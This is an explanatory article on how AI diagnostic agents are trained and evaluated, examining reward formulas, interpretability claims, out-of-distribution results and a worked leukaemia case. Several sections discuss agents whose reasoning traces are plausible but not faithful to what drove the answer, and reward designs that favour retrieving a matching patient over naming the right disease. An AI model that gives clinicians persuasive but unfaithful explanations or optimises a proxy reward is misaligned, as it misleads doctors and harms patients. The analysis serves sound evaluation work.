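# AI diagnostic agents: what case studies and interpretability analyses show about their reasoning

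## What is a diagnostic policy, and when is its reasoning trustworthy?

An AI diagnostic agent is a system that gathers information about a patient over several steps before it names a disease. It may question the patient, order tests or search the medical literature, and after each result it either chooses another step or stops. Answering a medical exam question, as a chatbot might, is easier because the question contains the whole case from the start.

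Developers of these agents report how often the final diagnosis is right, and many add worked cases and analyses of the agent's behaviour as a reason to trust it. Deep-DxSearch, an agent that consults disease guidelines, patient records and medical papers before it commits itself, is a typical example. In the abstract of the first version of their paper, from August 2025, its developers wrote that case studies and interpretability analyses highlight improvements in the agent's diagnostic policy and support clinicians in making more reliable preliminary diagnoses. (Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the outputs it does.)

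That sentence claims both that the software has become better at working up a patient and that doctors will diagnose more reliably with its help. A case study may well bear on the claim about the software, but it is harder to see how it could settle the claim about doctors if no doctor took part. The developers conceded in the same version that they had not yet evaluated the system's effect on clinicians in real-time settings. A later revision added a study with three physicians.

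### Agent, state, action, policy, trajectory

Most current diagnostic agents combine a large language model, retrieval, and reinforcement learning. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a large language model as a Transformer neural network with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on terabytes of text. Retrieval adds passages from an outside collection to the model's input. Reinforcement learning lets the model try sequences of actions and adjusts it to make the ones that earn a high numerical reward more probable.

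Suppose a 58-year-old smoker has had a pressing pain in his chest for two hours. In this simplified example, the agent can order an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), order a blood test for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), or name a diagnosis and stop. The agent's state is the information it has at a given moment. At the start, the state includes only the man's complaint and history. After an ECG, it also includes the result.

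Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, write this down compactly. The state after *t* examinations is

$$s_t = (I, E_t), \qquad E_t = \{(a_1, e_1), \dots, (a_t, e_t)\}$$

where *I* is the patient's initial inquiry, each *a* is an examination and each *e* is its result. The policy is then the rule that leads from this history to the next action:

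$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

Here π is the policy and θ stands for the model's parameters. The "~" means the agent draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same man might get a different work-up on a second run.

Suppose the policy starts by giving the ECG a probability of 0.7, the troponin test 0.2 and an immediate diagnosis 0.1. The agent samples from these probabilities and gets the ECG, which comes back normal. That result is added to the state, and the probabilities shift to, say, 0.8 for troponin, 0.15 for a diagnosis and 0.05 for a repeat ECG. The agent orders the troponin test, the level is high, and the agent diagnoses a heart attack. The full sequence (ECG, normal; troponin, high; heart attack) is the trajectory. The policy also covers when to stop testing, so the agent could have sampled a diagnosis right after the normal ECG, and it might then have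 diagnosed indigestion and sent the man home.

Real agents have more actions to choose from. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built one that can choose among 21 physical examinations, 42 diagnostic tests and eight specialist departments, and that typically makes 20 to 30 decisions per patient. It can also end a case by deferral, handing the patient to a human instead of naming a disease. Their formula differs slightly from the one above because they use "state" for the full situation, including the true diagnosis and findings the agent has not yet obtained, and let the policy act only on the visible history. This is a difference in notation, since the agent in both designs chooses based on what it has seen so far.

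Neither formula requires the model to explain its choice. The policy is the computation that turns the history into a choice, and it is encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A doctor can read the reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates as its reasoning ("the ECG is normal, but an early heart attack can look like this, so I will check troponin"). That text may not have influenced the choice, and much of the confusion about trustworthy agents comes from this possibility.

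### Correct, plausible, faithful, appropriately relied on

Calling an agent's diagnostic reasoning trustworthy can mean that the diagnosis is correct, that the reasoning is plausible, that it is faithful, or that clinicians rely on it appropriately. Any one of these can be true without the next being true.

Correctness is agreement with a reference diagnosis, which comes from the case record or a panel of physicians. Agents often return a ranked list, so researchers also measure top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first *k* answers. An agent can reach a correct diagnosis through bad reasoning. For example, it could correctly tell our smoker that he is having a heart attack but claim that a normal ECG proves it, an argument any cardiologist would reject.

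Less extreme versions of this occur in practice. Zhan and colleagues' agent reached the correct diagnosis in 37.1% of 2,500 evaluation cases. The figure fell to 32.5% when they counted a success only if the agent had also obtained at least half of the available test findings. So in roughly one in eight of its correct diagnoses, the agent had obtained less than half of those findings. Some of these short work-ups may have been sound, since one decisive test can make the others unnecessary, but we can't tell from accuracy alone which were sound and which were lucky.

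Reasoning is plausible if a competent reader finds it medically sound. It is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. The distinction in this form comes mainly from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses language software in general and criticizes researchers for conflating the two. Reasoning can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose an agent writes that a patient's high troponin, smoking and pressing pain together point to a heart attack. A cardiologist would agree with this reasoning, and could not tell from the text that the agent had relied on the words "query heart attack" in the referral letter. The agent would have given the same answer for any patient whose letter contained those words, whatever the troponin level.

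Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge by reading whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Human ratings of an explanation therefore measure its plausibility, which many medical researchers still ignore. Zhan and colleagues asked physicians to review 200 trajectories, and 83.0% of these received a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for grounding in the evidence. Zhan and colleagues concluded from such assessments that the trajectories are trustworthy and in line with human diagnostic reasoning. However, the sample contained only trajectories whose diagnosis had already passed as correct, so the scores don't measure how the reasoning reads when the agent is wrong.

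The physicians' scores still have some value, because a reviewer who compares the trace with the record can discover that the agent invented a test result, however well the trace is written. This comparison checks traceability, which means that each claim can be followed to a source or a recorded action. In the referral letter example, though, every claim is traceable, and the record does show a high troponin result, but that result did not produce the answer.

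Fluent models widen this gap. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language model training favours explanations that sound right over ones that describe the model accurately. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that an unfaithful but plausible explanation may deceive users about a model's rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this combination might be the worst case when important decisions depend on the explanation, and gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending. A doctor reading a diagnosis is in much the same position. Jacovi and Goldberg also held that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. The useful question is therefore how faithful the reasoning is, and on which kinds of case.

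Faithful reasoning can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the agent writes that its answer rests on the patient's high troponin level, and it would indeed have diagnosed indigestion if the level had been normal. But the blood sample came from another patient, and this patient does have indigestion. A tired doctor reads the agent's accurate account, does not check the name on the laboratory slip, and accepts the wrong diagnosis.

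That example shows a failure of appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and distinguished it from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, and researchers can judge whether it is appropriate only by checking whether the advice was right in each case. A doctor may trust a system highly and accept all of its wrong advice. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices as participants, so what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes mostly from people without expertise in the task.

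*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes for the cases in which exactly one of the two, person or machine, starts out right:

| Doctor's first judgement | AI advice | What the doctor does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
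| Wrong | Right | Keeps own judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |

The table excludes cases in which the doctor and the agent agree from the start, because these cases can't show whether the doctor relied on the advice. A doctor who already suspected a heart attack, and then reads that the agent suspects one too, may have relied on the advice or ignored it. To fill in the table, researchers have to record the doctor's judgement before they show the advice.

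### What each kind of evidence can test

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on explanations of language models, requires that a check on an explanation be capable of refuting it. This requirement helps to sort the evidence that developers offer for diagnostic agents, which falls into five kinds, given here in order of what they can test.

1. **One worked case.** It documents what the agent did with one patient and lets a reader judge whether the written reasoning for that patient is sound. It can refute a claim that the agent never does something. It gives no rates, and the developers usually picked the case.
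2. **Measurements over many cases.** These give rates, such as top-k accuracy, the number of tests per patient or the share of relevant findings that the agent obtained. A policy is a rule for all histories, so it takes many histories to describe one. If the cases are out-of-distribution data, from a source that contributed nothing to training, the measurements also test whether the policy holds up in unfamiliar surroundings.
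3. **Expert ratings.** They test whether the reasoning is plausible and, if the raters consult the record, whether it is traceable.
4. **Perturbation tests.** The experimenter changes the input, the evidence or the reasoning text and observes whether the answer changes. Only here does faithfulness come within reach.
5. **Trials with clinicians and patients.** They test whether doctors accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and, if they run long enough, whether patients fare better.

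One common perturbation test is erasure, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe for explanations that mark the important parts of an input. The experimenter deletes the marked parts and expects the answer to change, or deletes parts the explanation treats as unimportant and expects the answer to stay the same. For the man with chest pain, the experimenter would replace the high troponin with a normal one. If the agent still says "heart attack" and still calls the troponin decisive, that is evidence against the explanation. If it still says "heart attack" but stops mentioning troponin, the result is less clear, because a heart attack remains a reasonable suspicion in a smoker with pressing chest pain. A single altered case is rarely conclusive, so experimenters need many of them, and preferably the probabilities behind the answers too.

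A good trial does not make the other evidence unnecessary, because explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random but meaningful words when the output is correct, and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and so make better decisions, although every explanation is false about how the system works. Their better decisions show only that plausible explanations tend to go with correct answers.

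A doctor who diagnoses better with the system has good reason to use it even without evidence that its explanations are faithful, just as doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. But the benefit in the counterexample lasts only as long as good-looking explanations accompany correct answers. A different mix of patients or an update to the model could change that without making the explanations look any worse. Evidence of faithfulness would give some idea of when to expect this, and without it the only safeguard is to run the trial again.

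### What "preliminary" implies

A preliminary diagnosis is a first diagnosis or ranked list that a clinician still has to confirm. It relies on the clinician to catch errors, and the amount of work this takes depends on the error rate. Zhan and colleagues tested their agent on hard cases from published reports of rare diseases. A clinician who received its diagnoses for a hundred such patients would have about 63 wrong ones to deal with. Deferral can reduce that number if the agent defers on patients it would otherwise misdiagnose.

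For the remainder, the clinician has the test results, the reasoning trace and their own differential diagnosis, which is the set of diseases that could explain the findings and the work of telling them apart. The trace helps to catch errors only if it reads differently when the agent is wrong. If the reasoning behind wrong diagnoses is as polished as the reasoning behind right ones, a doctor may do worse with the trace than without it. The promise that Deep-DxSearch's developers made to clinicians depends on this difference. Most published case studies don't test it, because they show only good reasoning behind a correct diagnosis.

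## How is a diagnostic agent trained, and what do measurements of its policy show?

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well in training, so it helps to know how the scoring works before judging the resulting policy. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for every part of the reward used to train Deep-DxSearch, a diagnostic agent that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The paper also reports several measurements of the trained policy, which it calls an interpretability analysis. Some of these measure almost the same thing as the reward, which limits what we can learn from them.

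### Five actions and a library

Deep-DxSearch does not examine anyone. It receives the patient's symptoms, history and findings at the start, and after that it only consults a library and writes down its reasoning. Its policy is a rule for looking things up, and it could not have ordered a troponin test for the man with chest pain. At each step it chooses one of five actions:

- **Reason.** The agent writes a passage of analysis. Nothing comes back from outside.
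- **Lookup.** It names up to ten diseases and receives the typical symptoms of each.
- **Match.** It submits a list of symptoms and receives the records of similar patients, with their diagnoses.
- **Search.** It sends free-text questions to Wikipedia, the medical literature or a set of textbooks.
- **Diagnose.** It names up to five diseases and stops.

The agent's instructions allow one lookup, three matches and two searches per patient, in any order, with a passage of reasoning between any two of these actions. The actions draw on a library of symptom profiles for 16,371 diseases, about 177,000 patient records, 23.9 million abstracts from the PubMed database, 3.31 million Wikipedia documents and 18 medical textbooks. A separate language model condenses long documents before they reach the agent. The agent is a version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters.

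The match action turns out to matter most. A program converts each symptom into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "low platelets" and "thrombocytopenia" end up close together. For each symptom in the agent's query, the program finds the closest symptom in a stored patient's record, and it averages these similarities over the query:

$$\text{Sim}(P_q, P_i) = \frac{1}{|P_q|} \sum_{j} \max_{k} \cos\big(\mathbf{e}(p_{q,j}), \mathbf{e}(p_{i,k})\big)$$

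Here *P<sub>q</sub>* is the list of symptoms in the query, *P<sub>i</sub>* is the list for stored patient *i*, **e** is the conversion to a vector, and the cosine measures how close two vectors are. The program returns the patients with the highest averages.

The agent writes the query itself and can include symptoms that the patient does not have. For a repeated match, the instructions suggest adding symptoms that are common in the suspected diseases, possible complications, or signs of an earlier or later stage. An agent that suspects leukaemia can add bone pain to the query even if the patient never mentioned it, and the search will probably return more leukaemia patients. This is useful if the suspicion is right, but otherwise the retrieved records make a wrong idea look well supported.

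### What earns a reward

Zheng and colleagues score each finished trajectory with a formula that has a format gate, σ, and three rewards. The gate equals 1 if the trajectory obeys every formatting rule and 0 if it breaks any, for instance by giving no final diagnosis or making too many matches. Since σ multiplies everything else, one violation reduces the whole reward to zero.

The match reward depends on whether the agent found a patient with the right disease:

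$$R_M = \begin{cases} 0.5 - \min(0.1\,n,\ 0.3) & \text{if any returned record has the true diagnosis} \\ -\min(0.1\,n,\ 0.3) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *n* is the number of match actions, so each one reduces the reward by 0.1, up to a total of 0.3. To prevent the agent from repeating nearly the same query, a diversity rule requires at least two symptoms to change between consecutive matches. If fewer change, the agent loses both the match reward and the reward for its diagnosis.

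The search reward compares the diseases in the agent's search queries with the true diagnosis, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

$$R_S = \left(\frac{\text{tokens of the true diagnosis found in the searches}}{\text{all tokens of the true diagnosis}}\right)^{1/3}$$

The cube root gives partial matches high scores. If each word is one token, an agent that searches for "Crohn disease" when the patient has Wilson disease matches one of two tokens and scores 0.79 out of 1. Crohn disease is an inflammation of the bowel, whereas Wilson disease is an inherited build-up of copper.

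The reward for the diagnosis uses the same kind of word overlap, written *sim*, and adds the match reward to it:

$$R_D = 0.2 + 0.6 \cdot \text{sim} + R_M$$

The total is a weighted sum, which Zheng and colleagues cut off below 0 and above 1:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\sigma\,(w_S R_S + w_M R_M + w_D R_D)\big)$$

In the last stage of training the weights are 0.3 for searching, 0.3 for matching and 0.4 for the diagnosis. Suppose the agent makes two match actions, one of which returns a patient with the right disease. Its match reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Half the tokens of the true diagnosis appear in its searches, which gives 0.79. It names the right disease, so sim is 1 and the diagnosis reward is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.1. The format is correct, and the total is

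$$0.3 \times 0.79 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 1.1 \approx 0.77$$

The match reward enters this sum twice, once directly and once through the diagnosis reward. Collecting the terms makes the effect visible:

$$R = 0.08 + 0.3\,R_S + 0.7\,R_M + 0.24 \cdot \text{sim}$$

The agent's reward rises more for retrieving a patient with the right disease (0.35) than for going from a completely wrong diagnosis to the right one (0.24). The agent receives the 0.35 whatever it then concludes.

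This can even give a wrong diagnosis a higher reward than a correct one. For example, consider two other attempts on the same patient, with the same searches as above. An agent that finds a patient with the right disease at the first match but then names an unrelated disease gets a reward of 0.60. An agent that makes three fruitless matches but still names the right disease gets 0.35. Such reversals are probably uncommon, because an agent will usually be more likely to name the right disease after finding a patient who has it.

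The formatting rules require reasoning passages in certain places, but the reward doesn't depend on their content or on whether they led to the diagnosis. If the agent had filled them with irrelevant text and otherwise taken the same actions, it would have earned the same 0.77. The passages may still help the agent, since a language model's later output can depend on its earlier text. But as long as the actions and the answer were the same, training would reinforce irrelevant text as much as an honest account of the diagnosis.

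### How the scores change the policy

A score alone does not tell the model what to do differently. Zheng and colleagues use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same case. The model works through one patient's case a number of times. Because it samples its actions, the attempts differ. The training program scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread:

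$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a fixed earlier version of itself, which should also discourage irrelevant output.

Suppose the group consists of the three attempts above, with rewards of 0.77, 0.60 and 0.35, and a fourth that earned 0.18 after two fruitless matches and a wrong diagnosis. The average reward is about 0.47 and the standard deviation about 0.23. The best attempt gets an *A* of +1.3 and the worst gets −1.3. The attempt that found a similar patient but then named the wrong disease (0.60) gets +0.55, so training makes it more likely. The attempt that reached the right diagnosis after three fruitless matches (0.35) gets −0.55.

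Every token that the model wrote in an attempt receives the same *A*, so a sensible first query and a careless final paragraph both become more likely or both become less likely. Their separate effects can be distinguished only over many patients.

When Zheng and colleagues trained the model on all the rewards at once, it optimized one and neglected the others, whatever weights they tried. They therefore trained in four stages. The first three focused on searching, then matching, then diagnosis, with a weight of 0.9 on that stage's reward and 0.05 on each of the other two. The fourth used the balanced weights from the example. The matching stage improved the final diagnoses more than the diagnosis stage did. Zheng and colleagues took this as proof that guiding the process matters. It also suggests that much of the agent's accuracy comes from finding earlier patients with the same disease.

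### What the policy measurements measure

Zheng and colleagues trained a second version of the agent to show how the intermediate rewards affected the policy. This version, which they call the target-only baseline, had the same library and settings but received a reward only for the final diagnosis.

| Measurement | What it counts | Target-only baseline | Deep-DxSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom association (hit@20) | Matches in which at least one of the first 20 records has the patient's true disease | Only minor improvement in training | From 25.8% to 60.4% in training |
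| Differential diagnosis | Cases with the true disease among the agent's five answers | 45.0% after training | 71.1% after training |
| Length of the trajectory | Steps per case | About 3 | Over 5.5 |
| Irrelevance exclusion | Gain in top-5 accuracy in training when the library returns only irrelevant material | About 5 points | Nearly 10 points in the first version |

There is little reason to doubt the large rise in hit@20, but it mainly shows that training increased what it rewarded. The match reward gives the agent 0.5 whenever a returned record has the true diagnosis, and hit@20 measures how often one of the first 20 records does, so the two criteria are almost the same. The baseline received no reward for such records and barely improved at finding them.

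Zheng and colleagues interpret the rise in hit@20 as a better ability to link symptoms to relevant cases. They may be right, but the agent could also reach a high hit@20 by guessing the disease from the initial description and adding that disease's textbook symptoms to its query. The retrieved records would then mostly reflect the guess rather than provide new evidence for the diagnosis. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by restricting the queries to symptoms in the patient's record and measuring hit@20 again.

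The measure called "differential diagnosis" is top-5 accuracy in cases where the retrieved material already includes the true disease, so the agent succeeds if it puts that disease on a list of five. Even after training, Deep-DxSearch left it off the list in 29% of these cases, though the baseline did much worse. The task requires some selection, but it covers less than what clinicians mean by differential diagnosis, which includes knowing why one disease fits the findings better than another. An agent that copied the five most frequent diagnoses from the retrieved records might do quite well on this measure.

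Longer trajectories show that the intermediate rewards changed the agent's behavior. The target-only agent settled into a fixed routine of making a preliminary diagnosis, looking up the disease, matching cases and giving its final answer. Deep-DxSearch takes more steps and varies them, but this does not show whether the extra steps are good ones.

For the last measurement, Zheng and colleagues replaced the library's answers with irrelevant guidelines, records and articles. They reported in the first version of their paper that the agent's top-5 accuracy still rose by nearly 10 points during training, about twice the baseline's gain. The revised version describes the result differently, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain. When every retrieved document is useless, a correct diagnosis has to come from the patient's description and the model's own parameters.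 Accuracy could then rise because the agent learned to disregard bad documents, or because training taught it which diseases are common in these datasets. A comparison with the same agent working without any documents would help distinguish these explanations. Completely irrelevant documents are also easier to dismiss than a record of a similar patient with a different disease, which would worry a clinician more.

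### Which parts the accuracy depends on

Ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure the effect, give a clearer picture than the policy measurements. In the first version of the paper, removing the intermediate rewards lowered top-1 accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for common diseases and 22.1 points for rare ones. It also lowered what Zheng and colleagues call the hint score, the share of cases in which the agent mentions the correct disease anywhere in its reasoning, by 7.5 and 9.2 points respectively. They suggest that such a mention could help a clinician even when the final answer is wrong, though the clinician would have to notice it among the other diseases the agent considered and dropped.

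They also removed parts of the library one after another, retraining the agent each time. Without the model that condenses documents, accuracy fell by 5.2 points for common diseases and 5.6 for rare ones. When they also removed the PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia and the textbooks, accuracy recovered by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the uncondensed documents had been lowering it. Removing the disease guidelines lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Removing the patient records lowered it by far the most, by 11.8 points for common diseases and 17.5 for rare ones.

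This, together with the effect of the matching stage in training, makes it fairly clear that Deep-DxSearch diagnoses largely by finding an earlier patient with similar symptoms and using that patient's diagnosis. This may be the best available method for a rare disease that most doctors have never seen, but the agent's accuracy depends on whether the database contains such a patient.

### Familiar and unfamiliar patients

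The first version reports top-1 accuracy for each source of test cases. In this table, "with library" means the untrained model had the same instructions and could consult the same library. The final column shows the model after the full training.

| Source of the test cases | Model alone | With library | Deep-DxSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-Common (hospital records) | 8.8% | 13.2% | 35.2% |
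| PMC-Patients (published cases) | 17.7% | 24.4% | 40.3% |
| MedDialog (online consultations) | 17.9% | 24.7% | 48.8% |
| MIMIC-Rare (hospital records) | 7.9% | 16.5% | 52.1% |
| RareArena (published cases) | 6.5% | 10.1% | 28.1% |
| RareBench (rare-disease collections) | 18.1% | 34.7% | 70.5% |
| Mendeley (no training cases) | 22.2% | 26.6% | 31.1% |
| Xinhua-Rare (no training cases) | 20.0% | 27.6% | 35.1% |

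Training helps on every source of cases, but far less on the two that supplied no training data. The revised version has higher figures but the same pattern. There, the gain over standard retrieval is 29.7 points on cases from the training sources and 9.7 points, about two thirds less, on cases from new sources.

The patient database is probably part of the explanation. Zheng and colleagues filled it with cases left over from the same sources as the in-distribution tests. For example, they set aside 9,441 cases from the MIMIC hospital records for training and testing, and put the other 52,030 into the database. The agent can therefore compare a MIMIC test patient with thousands of former patients whose records were collected and processed in the same way. The overlap could be even closer for some published cases, because RareArena derives from PMC-Patients and the database contains cases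 from both. The revised version includes a test with near-duplicate records removed, to address the possibility that the agent simply finds the same patient twice, but the remaining records still share the conventions of their source with the test cases.

Some test cases may also leak, meaning they contain information that gives away the answer. In the revised version, a manual check found no leaks in 22 of 25 MIMIC-Rare cases. With so small a sample, the true share of leaking cases could plausibly be between about 4% and 30%. Leaks are unlikely to explain the whole gain on MIMIC-Rare, since the untrained model saw the same cases. But a trained agent may be better at exploiting them, and the 52% may overstate its accuracy on clean cases.

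The scoring may also favour the trained agent. In testing, a diagnosis counts as correct only if the core name of the disease matches the reference exactly, ignoring qualifiers such as "recurrent" or "bilateral". Zheng and colleagues mention that "fatty liver" fails to match "hepatic steatosis", the same condition, unless the source terminology links the two. This strict matching prevents generous grading, but an agent trained on thousands of reference diagnoses has learned the disease names these datasets use. An untrained model may identify the disease and be marked wrong for using a different name.

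The out-of-distribution tests include 757 Mendeley cases and 798 Xinhua cases. The Mendeley cases come from a structured table of associations between 85 diseases and 172 symptoms, compiled from the literature and medical databases, so they are closer to textbook descriptions than to patients in a clinic. The Xinhua cases are the more informative test because they come from real patients with rare diseases at a hospital in Shanghai. They have only about four symptoms each, compared with eight to twelve in the other rare-disease sources, which would make matching harder even without a change of hospital.

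On Xinhua-Rare, the revised version gives Deep-DxSearch a top-1 accuracy of 46.3%, against 45.1% for the next system, MAC, in which several language models act as consulting specialists. That is a difference of about ten of the 798 patients. In the first version, the two systems were 0.1 points apart, or about one patient, and Deep-DxSearch's accuracy on this hospital's patients was listed as 35.1% in one comparison and 45.2% in another. Given that 10-point gap, a lead of about one point is weak evidence that Deep-DxSearch is more accurate. The first version showed a larger lead in top-5 accuracy, 61.8% against 54.2% for the best competitor on that measure, and this may be the more relevant figure when a doctor will check the list.

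During the test, the agent could also consult the records of other Xinhua patients. The cases still count as out-of-distribution data because the hospital contributed nothing to training. A hospital with a large archive of its own could give the agent the same help, but a small clinic without one should expect less than 46.3%.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their agent with general-purpose models many times larger. On the in-distribution rare diseases in the first version, the agent reached 49.3% and DeepSeek-R1 reached 19.6%. At Xinhua, the agent reached 45.2% and DeepSeek-R1 reached 37.5%. DeepSeek-R1 dates from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a small trained agent still has an advantage.

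### Rewarding the choice of tests

Deep-DxSearch receives all its findings at the start. In a clinic, much of the work is deciding which findings to obtain, and other developers have tried to train agents to do this. Qiu and colleagues' DiagAgent orders examinations one at a time and decides when it has enough information.

Training such an agent on patient records runs into an obstacle. A record contains only the tests that doctors ordered, so if the agent asks for a scan that the patient never had, there is no result to give it. Qiu and colleagues trained a second language model, DiagGym, on hospital records to write a plausible result for any examination. Inside this simulation DiagAgent tries out different work-ups and collects a reward with three parts:

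$$R = w_1 D + w_2 E + w_3 T$$

Here *D* rewards an accurate diagnosis, *E* rewards relevant examinations, and *T* rewards using fewer turns. The developers choose the weights, *w*. The goals of *E* and *T* conflict, as they do in practice, because a thorough work-up takes longer.

The trained agent averaged 6.66 turns per patient, compared with about 2.5 for DeepSeek-v3, a much larger general model without this training. It recommended 52.1% of the examinations in the reference work-up, which physicians had derived from the record. That was more than four times the share recommended by its strongest competitors. It diagnosed 62.6% of cases correctly from the hospital database used in its training and 63.8% from three other sources. The next best model on those three sources, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 60.1%.

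Qiu and colleagues also gave DiagAgent the real results from the reference work-up and asked only for the diagnosis. Its accuracy on the hospital cases was 87.9%, 25 points higher than when it had to manage the investigation itself. Tests it failed to order probably explain part of this gap, and the use of simulated results instead of real ones when it managed the investigation may explain some of the rest. A high score on complete cases is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do when it has to gather the information.

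The 62.6% and 63.8% are hard to interpret because the test results were simulated. DiagGym generates each result with the patient's final diagnosis as an input, so its scan report for a patient with appendicitis may well be clearer than a radiologist's would have been. Three physicians reviewed 100 simulated cases, and a majority of them judged 95 coherent, but a coherent report can still be less ambiguous than a real one. DiagGym also generated the results for patients from the three other sources, so in that respect DiagAgent was still in the environment it had trained in. That could be one reason why its accuracy did not fall, whereas Deep-DxSearch's did.

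A separate score measures the quality of the investigation. Physicians wrote criteria for 399 of the cases, covering which examinations were necessary and in what order, and GPT-4o judged whether each trajectory met them. DiagAgent earned 32.9% of the weighted points on the hospital cases and 50.3% on the others, the best results of any system compared. Its score on the hospital cases was low even though it named the right disease in more than half of them.

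### Rewarding evidence only when the diagnosis is right

Zhan and colleagues took a different approach with TrustMed-RL, whose agent also orders tests. Instead of adding a reward for evidence to a reward for the diagnosis, they multiplied the two. Suppose a patient's record contains *M* examinations with images, such as scans, and the agent has obtained the specialist's report on *L* of them. The reward for the diagnosis is

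$$R^{\text{dx}} = d\left(0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{L/M}\right)$$

where *d* is the credit for correctness, from 0 to 1. (If the record contains no images, the reward is simply *d*.) For a correct diagnosis in a patient with four such examinations, this gives:

| Reports obtained | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.10 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.74 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

A wrong diagnosis earns no reward, however many reports the agent has collected. Under the Deep-DxSearch formula, by contrast, an agent that finds the right evidence but names the wrong disease can outscore one that gives the right answer. A lucky guess earns only 0.10. Because of the square root, the first report adds 0.45 and the fourth only 0.12, so the agent gains most from looking at some evidence before it answers. Ordering a scan, viewing the image or requesting the same report again does not count.

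The training method also assigns credit more finely than Deep-DxSearch's. It compares whole consultations with the same patient, as GRPO does, but also compares individual decisions made at a similar stage of the investigation. A good choice can therefore get some credit even if the consultation ended badly.

Reinforcement learning raised TrustMed-RL's accuracy to the 37.1% mentioned earlier, 12.4 points above what the same model had achieved by imitating example consultations. Under the stricter rule that also requires half of the test findings, TrustMed-RL scored 32.5%, 6.8 points above GPT-4o. This stricter score is somewhat more independent of the reward than hit@20 is for Deep-DxSearch, because TrustMed-RL's training rewarded only reports on images, while the evaluation also counted laboratory, physiological and pathology results. An agent that had only learned to collect image reports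 would not necessarily score well.

An agent earns the full reward only if it obtains every report, including those a sensible doctor would have considered unnecessary. Real scans take time and money and sometimes expose the patient to radiation, and the reward formula does not account for this. A limit on the number of interactions restrains the agent somewhat.

Zhan and colleagues call coverage a "grounding proxy", a stand-in for whether the diagnosis is based on the evidence. Coverage measures which reports the agent obtained, but not whether it used them. An agent that collected all four reports and then took its answer from two words in the referral letter would still receive the full reward.

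## What can a single worked case show?

Averages over thousands of patients do not show how an agent handles any one of them, so developers usually also include a worked example. In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues chose a patient with acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer in which immature white blood cells take over the bone marrow.

The agent first considered and dismissed alcohol-related explanations for the illness. It then submitted six features to the database of earlier patients and got back records with scattered diagnoses. For the next query it narrowed the list to three: thrombocytopenia (a low platelet count), hypertension (high blood pressure) and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). This time the database returned patients with leukaemia. The agent looked up candidate diseases in its guidelines and gave a ranked answer.

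This reasoning is persuasive only if the agent was right to narrow the diagnosis as it did, which is hard to justify medically. Hypertension and atrial fibrillation are common in older people, and neither points to leukaemia. A low platelet count can point to leukaemia, but it has many other causes. Heavy drinking can produce all three findings, so this query could do little to separate leukaemia from the explanation the agent had already dropped.

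The matching formula weights features equally, so narrowing from six features to three raised each one's share of the score from a sixth to a third. Doubling the weight of the platelet count was an advantage, but blood pressure and heart rhythm now made up the other two thirds of the score. Ignoring partial similarities, a stored patient with hypertension, an irregular heartbeat and normal platelets would score 0.67, and a leukaemia patient whose only match was a low platelet count would score 0.33. The leukaemia patients retrieved may well have been elderly people who also had both conditions.

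Doctors confirm this leukaemia by finding the immature cells in a blood film (a smear of blood under the microscope) or a bone marrow sample. The published case includes neither result. Zheng and colleagues may have cut them when they abridged the case, which has ellipses where text was removed, or left them out deliberately, since they excluded from their test cases any findings that merely restate the diagnosis. The printed evidence gives a doctor a reason to examine the patient's marrow, which is useful in a preliminary diagnosis, but it falls well short of showing that the patient has leukaemia.

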